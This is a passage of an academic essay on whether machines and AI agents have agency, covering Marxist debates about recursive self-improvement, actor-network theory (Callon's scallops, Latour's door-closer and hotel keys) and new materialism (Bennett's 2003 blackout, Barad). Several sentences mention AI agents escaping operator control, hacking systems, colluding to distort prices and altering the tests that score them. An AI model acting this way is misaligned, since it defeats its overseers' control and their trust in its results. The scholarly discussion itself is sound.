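Wittekindt was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon warned that a company could set an AI system to work on AI research, and that the system might then make itself more and more intelligent, a process researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. Wittekindt answers that with today's technology this "remains an impossibility", because many bottlenecks limit the pace of progress and the idea rests on a misunderstanding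 of how AI works.

His account of scaling gives this some support. If each large gain takes ten times the data and computing power, a program cannot achieve it through more reasoning alone, since somebody has to build the data centres. Foster reports that four companies planned in early 2026 to spend $650 billion that year, largely on data centres. But this suggests that self-improvement would be slow and expensive, not impossible. An AI system might also find ways to train models with less computing power.

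Ten days before Wittekindt's article appeared, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He has a commercial interest in making his products sound powerful, although he was arguing for a slower pace. The people doing the research say that self-improvement has begun, so "impossibility" is too strong a word.

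Other socialists concede more. *The silent bomb*, an article in the socialist journal *Links*, accepts that AI systems have "slipped out of control and attacked other systems", and that they may come to develop themselves. But it traces the problem to ownership and competition. It says the heads of the AI companies openly admit that they cannot stop on their own, because any company that slows down will lose to its competitors. Marx described the same competitive pressure on mill owners.

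The article suggests a distinction, which Wittekindt does not draw, between escaping an operator's control and being independent of capital. An AI agent can do things its operator has forbidden and still belong to a company, run on that company's computers and exist only because investors expect a profit. A Marxist can therefore accept that AI agents sometimes escape control and still deny that AI is independent of capital, however capable the agents turn out to be.

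The word "autonomous" causes trouble on the left, as it does in the industry. *Toward AI Realism*, published in the Marxist journal *Spectre*, defines AI as a machine that outputs "autonomous predictions, inferences, and actions in response to a prompt". Its examples include Google Maps and parking assistance in cars, so "autonomous" here can mean little more than that no person carries out each step.

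### Villarreal and the charge of remainder humanism

Nicolas Villarreal has been the most outspoken Marxist critic of these views. In *Marxism in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay for the socialist magazine Cosmonaut, he accepts that there is an AI bubble and that nobody should take all the companies' claims at face value. But he thinks language models are on the way to artificial general intelligence and regards left-wing scepticism about this as denial.

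His main example is an autumn 2025 editorial in the American magazine *n+1*, which predicted that AI's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* finds the same attitude in *The Nation* and *The New Republic*, and in the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". The shared idea is that a model merely produces statistically likely sequences of words, with no notion of what they refer to.

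The forecast in *n+1* was wrong within a year. Villarreal points out that models have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and AI agents have hacked real computer systems, including Hugging Face's. While he was writing, news came out that AI may have been instrumental in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of the hardest questions in mathematics.

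He concedes that the mathematical results mostly applied known techniques where nobody had tried them, and that the agents combined familiar kinds of exploit. "Yet the stubborn fact remains", he writes, that machines could not do this a year earlier. His concession gives only weak support to the Marxists he criticises. New combinations of old techniques are what one would expect from a machine made out of accumulated human work, but much human mathematics also applies known techniques to new problems.

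Some left-wing criticism never depended on the models being weak. Jutel's *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble* (2026) calls the industry "a monstrous waste of money and resources". A technology can work well and still be a waste of money, and Villarreal, who accepts that there is a bubble, could agree.

Villarreal accuses the sceptics of *remainder humanism*, a term from *Language Machines* (2025) by Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University. In an interview with Robin Manley, Weatherby describes it as the habit of saying "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly". Whenever machines learn to do something new, what counts as essentially human shrinks to whatever remains. A teacher who said in 2015 that only people could write a competent essay might now say that only people can mean what they write. Weatherby's own examples are the linguists Emily Bender, who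 locates the essence of language in the speaker's intent, and Noam Chomsky, who holds that language is really cognition, not words.

Weatherby makes the same charge against people who expect superintelligence. In his view, they accept the contest between humans and machines, assume the machines will win and ask what will be left for us. He says they are trying to survive "an event that is not occurring". Weatherby would therefore probably apply the term to Villarreal, who borrows it from him.

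The two men also disagree about language. Weatherby follows the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its meaning from its place among other words. French *mouton* covers both the animal and the meat, while English "sheep" covers only the animal, because English also has "mutton". Training a model compresses an enormous body of text into a single matrix of numbers and so captures relations of this kind. Weatherby compares this with Marx's theory of value, in which a commodity's value also depends on its relation to all the others. He concludes that models produce real language, but denies that anyone has captured intelligence and doubts that intelligence is a coherent idea.

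*Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines* (2025) highlights Weatherby's remark that "language is not thought or meaning as such". Henry Farrell, quoted by Carrigan in *The most important book about LLMs that currently exists*, reads Weatherby's book as saying that models are "creative without intentionality". On that reading, a model can write a fluent threatening letter without anyone having made a threat.

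Villarreal thinks Weatherby stops too soon and proposes that "language is in fact thinking". If so, a system that can learn and use linguistic signs is already intelligent. He starts from structural Marxism, the school of the French philosopher Louis Althusser, which explains people's ideas by the social structures they live in and gives little weight to their individual purposes. This makes his conclusion easier to reach, because if the architect's plan comes largely from a language and training shared by his whole society, it is less obvious why a model trained on the same language could not have one.

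In *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (2023), Villarreal argued against utopian and dystopian prophecies, but guessed that "artificial universal machines" could exist by 2040. These machines could do any kind of labour, much as a computer can run any program. He still stands by the date. Kjøsen found that Marx defined labour power in equally general terms.

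### What the sceptics can answer

The charge of remainder humanism counts against anyone who denied that machines could do something they have since done. It doesn't weaken Foster's claim about value or the claim that AI belongs to capital, because neither depends on machines being limited, and a company can own even a universal machine.

Sceptics can also point out that some of their criteria for agency predate ChatGPT and so were not devised to exclude it. In 2009, Barandiaran and his colleagues required an agent to have goals of its own. Marx set his criterion in 1867, when he wrote that an architect has a plan in his imagination before he builds. That criterion is harder to defend now that AI agents write plans, because sceptics must explain what a plan in the imagination has that a written one lacks.

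One explanation is that the machine does not understand its plan. In *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication*, Nieto adopts the sociologist Elena Esposito's idea that models participate in communication but process information statistically, without understanding it. He links this to what Marx called the "humanization of nature", and treats the models as embodiments of human communicative abilities and social relations. Unlike *n+1*'s account, his allows for models to improve considerably. Its weakness is that it is hard to say what a model would have to do to count as understanding, and a critic may suspect that nothing would be enough.

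Animals pose a problem for Villarreal's claim that language is thinking. A dog that finds the door shut and goes round to the window has no language, but it seems to be solving a problem. Villarreal could reply that language is one way of thinking and that dogs have another. That claim is weaker, but it would still be enough for his argument about machines.

The sceptics' best answer is that intelligence and aims are different things. A machine could be as capable as a person at every task and still receive each task from somebody else. Neither the theory of value nor the record of solved problems settles whether reinforcement learning can give a machine preferences of its own, because that depends on what training does to a model. Without such preferences, Villarreal's universal machine could do every job in an office and have no more reason to choose one job over another than a thermostat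 has to prefer one temperature to another.

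## Actor-network theory and the agency of things

Marxists and their critics argue over whether a machine could have aims, while actor-network theorists leave that question open and ask what people and things contribute to one another's actions. Latour, Callon and Madeleine Akrich, who were colleagues at the Paris School of Mines, and the British sociologist Law devised their vocabulary for case studies, many of them about everyday objects, and it is easiest to follow in those cases.

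### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows three marine biologists who tried to rescue a scallop fishery in Brittany. By the early 1970s, starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had almost wiped out the scallops near Brest. St Brieuc Bay was doing better because its boats stayed in port for half the year. Its scallops lose their coral (the orange roe) in spring and summer, and customers preferred scallops with coral. The catch there was still falling.

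The biologists worked for CNEXO, a public body for marine research. On a visit to Japan they had seen farmers raise scallop larvae on collectors hung in the sea, out of reach of predators. The farmers then spread the young scallops on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later. At a conference in Brest in 1972 the biologists discussed doing the same in St Brieuc Bay, which has a different species, *Pecten maximus*. Nobody knew whether its larvae would anchor themselves to anything, because the fishermen had only seen adults and scientists had hardly studied the animal.

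Callon calls what the biologists did next *translation*, in which one actant enlists others and changes their aims and its own in the process. He divides it into four moments, which can overlap.

In *problematisation*, the biologists defined what the other groups needed. They described the fishermen as greedy in the short term but anxious to keep their livelihood, and other scientists as eager for knowledge. They assumed the scallops could anchor and survive if they had shelter. On this account, all three groups had a stake in whether *Pecten maximus* anchors, which the biologists proposed to find out. The biologists had made their own research an *obligatory passage point*, which the others had to go through to get what they wanted.

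*Interessement* means getting between the other actors and whatever else might draw them away. The word comes from the Latin for "to be between". The biologists hung ropes in the bay carrying fine-meshed bags of material on which the larvae could settle. The bags let water through but kept starfish out and stopped the young scallops from drifting away. The biologists also held meetings for the fishermen's representatives, drew them graphs of the shrinking stock, and wrote papers for other scientists.

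*Enrolment* happens if the others accept the roles offered to them. The larvae were the hardest to enrol. Only four of the six ropes worked properly, and the larvae settled best in the innermost part of the bay, where the tidal currents were weakest. Straw and broom supports packed too tightly for water to circulate. The biologists moved and altered the collectors in response, and Callon calls these adjustments negotiations with the scallops. Negotiations with people were easier. Other scientists accepted the number of anchored larvae as significant, provided that the biologists acknowledged earlier work, and the fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

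In *mobilisation*, a few members come to represent a whole group. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates represented all the fishermen. Callon compares counting larvae to counting votes, since in both cases someone gains the right to speak for a silent group by counting. In November 1974 the three biologists could tell a meeting in Brest that scallops anchor and that the fishermen wanted to restock the bay.

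Callon calls what happened next *dissidence*. In the following years the biologists put out their collectors again and found them empty. One Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen took the scallops from the first batch, which were growing on the seabed inside a concrete barrier. The biologists' colleagues, their laboratory director and their funders began to have doubts. Callon writes of the "silent mutinies of scallops and fishermen". The biologists responded by changing the collectors and launching a campaign to educate the fishermen.

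An account that mentioned only the fishermen could not explain this failure, because even if they had all obeyed the rules, the bay could not have been restocked without larvae. But the word "mutinies" covers two very different events. The fishermen knew about the scheme, saw a chance to profit at Christmas and raided the reserve. The larvae, as far as anyone knows, just drifted past. Both affected the outcome, but Callon's vocabulary does not distinguish the fishermen's intentional action from the larvae's drifting.

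### Symmetry as a rule of method

Callon warns readers in a note not to "impute anthropomorphism" to his phrases. He does not care whether the scallops' behaviour comes from their genes or from "divinely ordained schemes". The biologists supposed that scallops attach themselves and that fishermen follow their short-term interests, and for Callon this is enough to say that both act. He likewise says he ascribes no motives to the currents that spoiled the experiments.

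Callon adopts three rules. The observer takes no side in the dispute, whether it is about shellfish or society, and does not decide beforehand where nature ends and society begins. The observer also describes people and things in the same vocabulary, a rule Callon calls *generalised symmetry*. The term adapts the sociologist David Bloor's idea that sociologists should explain true and false scientific beliefs by the same kinds of cause.

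Callon adopted the rules because he thought sociologists of science were inconsistent. They questioned what scientists said about nature, then explained scientific disputes by social class or professional interests as if nobody questioned those. But sociologists have argued about classes and interests for as long as their discipline has existed. He reasoned that if sociological knowledge is as disputable as biological knowledge, it can't be a secure basis for explaining biology.

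A rule about vocabulary is a weaker commitment than a statement about what the world contains. Callon says that an infinite number of vocabularies would do, and that his own story is no more and no less valid than others. In a dialogue in Latour's *Reassembling the Social* (2005), a professor tells a student that the theory is "about how to study things, or rather how not to study them". On this reading, a researcher can follow the rule and still believe that only people have purposes, just as an accountant can enter wages and electricity in the same ledger without believing that workers and electricity are alike.

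### The door-closer

*Where are the missing masses* (Latour, 1992) analyses doors, starting from a note posted one February on a door at La Halle aux Cuirs, a Paris building that housed a centre for the history of science. The note read, "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". *Groom* is a French trade name for an automatic door-closer. An earlier version of the paper, *Mixing Humans with Non-Humans* (1988), was credited to Latour and Jim Johnson, a co-author Latour had invented.

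Latour works out what a thing does by imagining it gone and listing the work people would then have to do. Without a door, everyone who went in would have to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again. A hinged door needs only a gentle push. He calls this transfer of work *delegation*. However, hinges don't make people shut the door behind them, so heat escapes. The building's managers could train every visitor, or hire a porter and train only him. But they would have to pay and supervise the porter every day, whereas hinges need only a little oil after the carpenter has fitted them.

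They could also fit a spring, but a strong spring slams the door, so regular visitors learn to keep their distance and newcomers get bloody noses. A hydraulic piston stores the energy of each person's push and uses it to close the door slowly. But the push has to be fairly hard, and Latour's small nephews and grandmother could not get through such a door unaided. He takes from Akrich the term *prescription* for the behaviour that a device requires of its users, and a door's prescription can shut people out even if nobody meant it to.

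Delegation can also go from machines to people. Drivers who have learnt how a car works no longer need the manual, and Latour notes that specialists in robotics had given up on total automation because people do many jobs better. The substitute does not always have to be sophisticated. A British newspaper reported that cardboard policemen beside Danish roads had cut speeding by a third.

Latour defends the joke that the door-closer was on strike. He thinks a door-closer is already anthropomorphic because people made it, it does a person's job, and it shapes what people do. These points are true, but they don't show that a door-closer can have a grievance. Managers could end a porter's strike by raising his pay, whereas this door-closer needed a new spring. Latour mentions in a note that the spring had failed while the piston still worked.

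He distinguishes an *actant*, which is anything that acts, from an *actor*, which is whatever people treat as the source of an action. His example is a sixteenth-century roasting spit in the old hospital at Beaune. The cook winds up a heavy stone, which drives both the spit and a small figure called le Petit Bertrand, who smiles, moves his head from side to side and seems to turn the meat. Le Petit Bertrand is an actor in this sense, although he does none of the work. The distinction is useful when someone says that a machine did something, because the part of the system that gets the credit may not be the part that produced the result.

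### Programme and anti-programme

In *Technology is Society Made Durable*, a chapter in Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters*, Latour (1991) describes a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their room keys at the desk instead of walking off with them. He asks them to, and few do. He puts up a sign, and a few more comply. Then he attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, and nearly everyone hands it in. Latour calls the behaviour the manager wants the manager's *programme*, and guests' behaviour that runs against it an *anti-programme*.

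Each step has a drawback for the manager. To weight the keys, he needs an inventor, and the inventor needs somebody to make the weights. If guests began breaking the weights off, he would have to solder the rings. He could stop the losses entirely by posting guards to search people at the doors, but he would drive his guests away. So he stops at the weights and accepts that a few keys will go missing, through bad faith or, in Latour's phrase, "exceptionally distracted professors".

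The manager gets his keys back because the guests want to get rid of a lump of metal that makes their pockets bulge, and no longer because he asked. Latour uses "translation" for the way the order changes as it reaches the guests. He concludes that power is something to explain and not a cause, since the manager's hold over his guests lasts only as long as he keeps up the signs, the reminders and the weights.

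The weight works because guests prefer not to carry it. Someone who didn't mind a heavy pocket would still take the key to the museum. The hotel key is therefore good evidence that things affect what people do, but the explanation still relies on people acting for reasons.

Keymolen (2018), in *Trust in the networked era*, updates the hotel key example. Replacing a plastic keycard costs the hotel very little, so the manager no longer needs guests to return it. The hotel has reduced its potential loss instead of trying to change guests' behaviour. In 2014 the Hilton chain invested 500 million dollars in digital services, including an app that turns a guest's phone into the key. The hotel can then collect data about its guests, who have little control over the data and must trust the hotel. Keymolen's update shows that changing the device can reverse who is vulnerable to whom, even though both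 devices open the same door.

Designers cannot always foresee anti-programmes. Akrich studied a solar lighting kit that French engineers had designed for use in developing countries. To protect the battery, the engineers included a device that cut off the current before the charge ran too low. When their lights went out, users called the electrician in the evening to complain, until he wired in a bypass.

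Law applied the approach on a much larger scale, to the Portuguese sea route to India. Ships that sailed down the African coast struggled to return against the wind and current, so sailors learnt to steer far out into the Atlantic to pick up winds that would carry them home. This required sturdy ships with small crews, compasses, and eventually tables and simple instruments that let an ordinary navigator find his latitude. Law includes the winds in the explanation along with the king's orders, because the ships would not have returned if the Portuguese had ignored either.

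### The citizen and the gun

The chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999) in which Latour describes the speed bump also discusses the American debate over gun control. Campaigners for it say that guns kill people, and hold that a gun can turn a decent citizen into a killer. The gun lobby answers that people kill people, and that a gun is a neutral tool that only helps its owner carry out what he already intended.

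Latour describes an angry man who wants to hurt someone but can't manage it alone, so he picks up a gun. He may then injure his enemy as he originally meant to, or he may simply do what the gun's design lends itself to. Latour thinks the most common outcome is that a new goal emerges. The man wanted only to injure, but with the gun in his hand he wants to kill. Latour calls this *goal translation*. Both the man and the gun change when he picks it up, so Latour attributes the deed to the two together.

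This is plausible, but it is a claim about psychology, and a single imagined case can't show how often it happens. Even if it happens often, the man is the one who forms the new goal, though the gun puts killing within his reach. A philosopher who reserves action for beings with reasons could accept the story up to Latour's last step, where the pair becomes the agent. How to divide the blame between man and gun is a separate question, since someone can explain a shooting partly by the gun and still hold only the gunman responsible.

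### What counts as an actor

In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour defines an actor minimally, as anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs. To test whether a thing is an actor, a researcher asks whether it changes what some other agent does, and whether any trial could detect that change. A hammer passes because driving in a nail with one is different from doing it without one. Latour does not mean that the hammer causes the carpenter to hit the nail. He says a thing can allow, encourage, suggest, hinder or rule out an action, all of which lie between determining the action and merely being present while it happens.

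In his hotel chapter, Latour defines an actant more demandingly, as "a list of answers to trials". The metal weight annoys guests, melts in a furnace, and turns white or grey when it breaks. Latour adds that the longer the list, the more active the actor. This gives actor-network theory a way to rank things, and an AI agent would rank far above a door-closer because people can set it so many more tasks and obstacles. But the list records only how a thing has responded under test, not whether any of the responses had a reason behind it.

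Edwin Sayes reviewed statements of this kind in *Actor–Network Theory and Methodology* (2014) and found four meanings of nonhuman agency. First, things make lasting human societies possible. Latour contrasts humans with baboons, which must keep settling who ranks above whom because they have little besides their own bodies to settle it with. Second, things act as *mediators*, which alter what passes through them, as the hotel weight altered the manager's order. Third, things belong to moral and political groupings. A seat belt that stops the car from starting until it is fastened takes over part of the driver's duty. Fourth, a thing gathers actions from other times and places. The hotel weight brings the work of the foundry and the inventor to the front desk, much as a machine embodies dead labour for Marx, although Latour would also count the contribution of the ore.

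None of the four involves an inner aim. Sayes concludes that the theorists use a minimal idea of agency, detached from intention and free will, to make researchers investigate what things contribute rather than decide in advance. An editors' note to a reprint of Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses* likewise says that the approach does not claim that machines think like people or decide how to act.

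Latour sometimes sounds less modest. In the essay on the door-closer, he asks whether such devices are not "our brethren" and whether they don't deserve consideration. Lash (1999), in *Objects that Judge*, reads him as an advocate of the rights of objects and spokesman for a "parliament of things". The case studies in actor-network theory don't depend on a doctrine about the moral standing of machines, and they don't support one, though it is understandable that some readers take the theory that way.

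### Who speaks for the scallops

The British sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked the approach in *Epistemological Chicken* (1992). The title refers to a game in which children run across the road in front of cars, and the last to cross wins. Collins and Yearley thought sociologists of science were competing in the same way to hold the most extreme position.

Collins and Yearley's main objection is that Callon includes the scallops among his actors but learnt what they did from the biologists. He relied on the biologists' papers, the records of their meetings and about twenty interviews, and would need to be a marine biologist himself to give an independent account of the scallops. Collins and Yearley preferred to treat the biologists' findings as human judgements that might have gone another way, and to ask what persuaded their colleagues. In their view, Callon's symmetry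 restores to scientists an authority that sociologists had spent years questioning, so a philosophically radical method has conservative results. They also ask whether full symmetry would require telling the story from the other side, with the scallops enlisting the biologists to protect them from the fishermen, a version that Callon's vocabulary allows.

They also objected to the door-closer example. When Latour imagines the device gone, they argued, he already knows what would happen because everyone is familiar with doors, so the exercise adds only new words. Latour admits in a note that Collins is right about the "dangers in such a counterfactual method", but says he uses it only to set out his terms. In real research, he says, the instructions built into a device can usually be found somewhere, for instance in manuals, training sessions or engineers' plans. Accidents also bring many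 of them to light. After the space shuttle exploded, investigators collected thousands of pages on what each part should have done.

Callon and Latour replied to Collins and Yearley in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bath School!* They refused to choose between giving scientists authority over things and giving sociologists authority over people. Instead, they studied how anyone gains or loses the right to speak for others, human or not. They said they held neither that people and artefacts are the same nor that they are radically different, and that their research left the question open.

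Callon's own text partly supports Collins and Yearley. He explains the empty collectors by currents, water temperature and predators, and adds that this "at least is the interpretation of the researchers". He is treating the biologists' statements as claims, as Collins and Yearley would want. Yet two sentences later he says in his own voice that the scallops "become dissidents". Any fisherman could have seen that the collectors were empty, but Callon needs the biologists to explain why, and on that point he has no independent way of speaking for the scallops. The same difficulty arises when a company reports what its AI agents did and outsiders cannot see the logs.

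### Bloor's objection and Latour's reply

Bloor disliked what became of his idea of symmetry after Callon extended it. Latour had accused the Edinburgh school, to which Bloor belonged, of using society to explain nature. In *Anti-Latour* (1999), Bloor answers that the school explains people's *beliefs* about nature, and that Latour confuses a thing with what people say about it.

Bloor says that things affect our beliefs but often can't explain why people disagree. Early in the twentieth century, the physicists Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft both measured the electric charge on tiny drops and particles. Millikan concluded that charge always comes in multiples of one smallest unit, and Ehrenhaft concluded that it does not. Since the electrons were the same for both, their disagreement must come from something that differed between them, such as their expectations or their way of handling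 awkward readings, and this is where a sociologist should look.

Latour replied in *For David Bloor… and Beyond* that if the electrons have the same effect whatever anyone believes, they make no difference to the account and so, on his definition, do not act. He suspects that Bloor includes things only to avoid being called an idealist, and gives them no role. For Latour, what a thing can do varies with the laboratory, the apparatus, and who and what else is present when people test it.

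Whether Latour or Bloor is right depends on which cases are compared. The same biologists, with much the same equipment and convictions, caught about a hundred larvae early on and none in later years. Their beliefs can't explain the change, so something in the bay must have made the difference, as Latour would say. But suppose two scientists in the audience at Brest had disagreed about whether a hundred larvae were enough to prove that the species anchors. Both would have been judging the same larvae, so Bloor's advice to look at the scientists would be sound. Neither comparison requires the larvae to have purposes.

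### Actor-network theory applied to AI

The criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli applies actor-network theory to AI agents in *A Criminology of Machines* (2025). He criticizes other criminologists for treating AI only as a tool, either for research, such as predicting who will reoffend, or for committing crimes. Because AI agents now interact with one another without a person in between, he wants criminologists to treat them as part of society. He takes from the theory the principle that people and things are actants of equal importance for analysis, and he divides AI agency into computational, social and legal dimensions.

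He uses the word "crime" carefully. Two AI agents that collude to distort prices in an online market may depart from what people expect of them, and so be deviant, without breaking any law. Other conduct breaks a contract or a regulation, and only some of it falls under criminal law. He also asks whether machines will merely mimic human offenders and, if they don't, whether theories of crime designed for people will be useful.

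Parts of Campedelli's argument fit badly with the theory he borrows. He presents society as a network of people that took in machines in recent decades and is now gaining ties between machines. Latour denies that society was ever made only of people and calls the notion "bizarre". Campedelli also sets institutions aside as collectives of humans, whereas Latour holds that purposeful action properly belongs to them.

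Campedelli justifies his change of view by saying that the new agents can communicate, plan and perceive their surroundings, unlike older techniques such as the *random forest*, which makes a prediction by combining many simple decision trees. But if a judge relies on a random forest's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend, the estimate affects how long the prisoner stays in jail. The random forest was therefore already an actant in Latour's sense, and criminologists could have studied it as one. Actor-network theory justifies paying attention to machines in general, but Campedelli's reason for paying particular attention to AI agents now comes from computer science.

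In his commentary *How social theory missed a Copernican moment with large language models* (2026), Agirdag argues that social theorists already had ideas that could have helped people anticipate and interpret language models, but seldom helped design the models. His three cases are actor-network theory's account of nonhuman agency, educational theories of attention, and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view of communication as a system that refers to itself. He does not claim that any of these was a blueprint for a model. He also blames the organisation of the AI industry, where commercial plans and benchmark scores favour some kinds of knowledge over others.

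Engineers could perhaps have used Latour's idea of the anti-programme, though it is hard to test what difference reading him would have made. When a programming agent learns to alter the tests that score it, its developers can protect the test files, but they may then have to deal with another trick. This closely resembles the hotel manager's situation, in which each safeguard responded to the last evasion. In the hotel, however, the anti-programme came from the guests rather than the metal weight, whereas here it comes from the agent itself.

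## New materialism and the agency of matter

Callon asked researchers to describe scallops and fishermen in the same words, but he declined to say what scallops are like in themselves. New materialists, by contrast, hold that matter really is active. For them, calling a river or a machine passive is a mistake about the world, not just an unhelpful choice of words.

### Why Coole and Frost wanted a new materialism

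In 2010 the political theorists Diana Coole and Samantha Frost published a collection of twelve essays titled *New Materialisms*. The title is plural because the contributors had no common doctrine. In the opening chapter, *Introducing the New Materialisms*, Coole and Frost explain that some of this work treats matter itself as lively, while some asks how biotechnology changes our ideas of life and the human. They also count studies of the global economy as new materialism, including revised versions of Marxism.

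Coole and Frost trace the idea of passive matter to René Descartes, who in the seventeenth century defined matter as uniform, inert stuff with length, breadth and thickness. In Isaac Newton's physics, developed soon afterwards, a billiard ball at rest stays where it is until something pushes it. Coole and Frost think this picture also flattered people, because if matter is inert, the mind that measures it seems separate from it and entitled to master it.

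Marx, Nietzsche and Freud were materialists who learnt their science in the nineteenth century. Coole and Frost argue that Newton's mechanics shaped these thinkers' idea of matter, and that later physics and biology have made that idea obsolete. The charge against Marx is indirect, but parts of *Capital* fit it. In chapter 7, the architect's imagination supplies the form and the building material receives it, and materials left to themselves mostly decay. Coole and Frost still credit Marx with showing that markets and other arrangements that seem natural are products of history. They want to keep his analysis of capitalism and drop the idea that history is heading for communism.

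From the 1970s, many scholars explained social life through language and culture. Coole and Frost think the more radical of them also treated matter as a blank surface for culture to write on. The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad had already made the same complaint in *Posthumanist Performativity* (2003), which begins, "Language has been granted too much power". Climate change and genetic engineering made the complaint seem urgent, because nobody can understand either by studying only how people talk about it.

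The scientific part of the case is weaker. Coole and Frost point out that an atom is mostly empty space, and that in complex systems such as the weather a tiny disturbance can have enormous effects. But a door made of such atoms still stays shut until somebody pushes it. The standard equations for chaotic weather are deterministic, so forecasting errors come from imprecise measurements and don't show that the air could have done something else. Both examples show at most that matter makes a difference, and few of Newton's followers would have denied that the wind does. Coole and Frost concede that there is "no simple passage" from science to ethics. They claim only that new science gradually changes how educated people picture the world, which is plausible.

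### Thing-power

Jane Bennett, a political theorist at Johns Hopkins University, got her main idea one sunny June morning in Baltimore, when she saw a work glove, a mat of oak pollen, a dead rat, a bottle cap and a stick lying in the grate over a storm drain. At first she regarded them as litter, which interested her only as a sign of what people had been doing. Then the sun caught the glove, and the objects began to hold her attention for their own sake. In *Vibrant Matter*, Bennett (2010) calls this *thing-power*, the ability of inanimate things "to animate, to act, to produce effects".

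Bennett's encounter with a dead rat in a gutter is weak evidence for thing-power, because the change that morning was largely in her. She says she was thinking of Henry David Thoreau, who had taught her to look at things this way. Her example of the New Jersey garbage hills, taken from the travel writer Robert Sullivan, is better. Microbes in the buried rubbish give off methane and carbon dioxide, and a black liquid full of heavy metals trickles towards the groundwater. After people threw the rubbish away, it went on doing things that none of them intended. Bennett wants to know what such decay does next, whereas Marx mentions rotting yarn as a loss of past labour.

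Thing-power draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza's idea that each thing strives to continue in existence. He applied it even to a falling stone, which "is endeavouring" to keep moving. But a stone can last for a million years without doing anything, whereas a bacterium has to feed itself to survive. Calling both striving makes it harder to say what the bacterium has that the stone lacks.

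### The blackout of August 2003

Bennett admits that thing-power makes each object look like a small agent working alone. To correct this, she borrows the word *assemblage* from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. She uses it to mean an ad hoc grouping of people and things whose effects belong to the whole and not to any one member. No member directs an assemblage, though some have more influence than others. An assemblage can hold together for years even while its parts work against one another.

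Her example is the North American electricity grid, which partly collapsed on 14 August 2003. The blackout affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada and shut down more than a hundred power plants, including 22 nuclear reactors.

In Bennett's account, a shortage of *reactive power* helped to cause the 2003 North American blackout. In the grid's alternating current, voltage and current rise and fall in waves. When the two waves are in step, they deliver *active power*, which lights lamps and heats hairdryers. The motors in refrigerators and air conditioners also need reactive power, in which the waves are out of step. Reactive power does not turn the motor, but it maintains the voltage that active power depends on. It also dissipates over distance, so power plants need to produce it near the people who use it.

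Several groups of people had made reactive power scarce. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had won a change in the law in 1992 that separated electricity generation from distribution, so companies could buy power in one region and sell it in a distant one. These sales put a heavier load on long transmission lines, which made the lines use more reactive power. A plant that made more reactive power had less active power to sell, and the transmission companies could not compel it to make more. Meanwhile, consumers used more electricity every year, with the government's encouragement, and energy companies took profits out of the grid without maintaining it.

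That day, several generators in Ohio and Michigan shut down for unrelated reasons, which changed the flow of power over the lines. A brush fire burnt one line, and others touched trees. The remaining lines had to carry more power, and wires can withstand only so much heat. Power plants have devices that disconnect them from the grid before they are damaged, and each plant that disconnected increased the strain on the rest. Twenty generators along Lake Erie disconnected in one minute. Power that had been flowing along the lake's southern shore reversed direction and looped from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan.

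Bennett concludes that the blackout had no single doer, only "a doing and an effecting by a human-nonhuman assemblage". She calls this *distributive agency*, and thinks that blame applies to an assemblage only loosely. But the members of this assemblage differ greatly. The brush fire only made a difference to what happened. The disconnecting devices were goal-directed in the way a thermostat is, since they measured the voltage and acted to protect the plant. The commissioners who sought the new law acted intentionally, though they did not intend to cause a blackout.

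Bennett blurs these differences when she writes that electricity sometimes "chooses its path on the spot". By her own figures, when a company in the Pacific Northwest sells power to Utah, 33 per cent of it flows through southern California and 30 per cent through Arizona. This may surprise a trader who chose a contract specifying a direct route, but the electricity did not choose its path. Current divides among all the available lines according to how strongly each one impedes it, so engineers can calculate the shares in advance.

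A list of actants also doesn't show which of them mattered most. The official American and Canadian investigation of the blackout found that FirstEnergy, an Ohio company, had let trees grow too close to its lines, and that the alarm software in its control room had failed, so its operators did not know how serious the problem was. Someone who wanted to prevent the next blackout would start with those failures. The media theorist Cubitt (2010) objects instead that sudden breakdowns of this kind "cannot be understood apart from the political economy of capital". This is partly unfair to Bennett, who discusses deregulation and explains why reactive power did not pay.

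Bennett takes the word "actant" from Latour but uses it to make a claim about nature. Latour's example of a hotel manager who attaches weights to his keys works whether or not metal is lively. Bennett says she wants to describe "a vitality intrinsic to materiality", so a hotel key would have what she calls thing-power even if it lay in a locked drawer and affected nobody. By Latour's test, that key would not be an actant.

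### Barad's intra-action

Barad's main book, *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007), is harder to follow, partly because it questions whether there are separate things to begin with. In Kleinman's interview *Intra-actions*, Barad says the usual word "interaction" assumes individuals that exist independently before they meet, as two billiard balls do. Barad instead uses *intra-action* for relations through which the related parties first become distinct. Speed and Disley, in a chapter on data-driven systems, describe this as relations coming before the things they relate.

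Barad developed this from the work of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr on measurement. Suppose a physicist wants to know where a particle is. She can let it strike a photographic plate, but the plate must be bolted down, or the mark will not show the particle's position in the laboratory. To find its momentum, she needs a plate that is free to move, so that she can calculate the momentum from the recoil. No plate can be both fixed and free at once. Bohr concluded that "position" and "momentum" each have no definite meaning for the particle until the physicist has set up the corresponding arrangement, so she is not simply ignorant of one of the two quantities.

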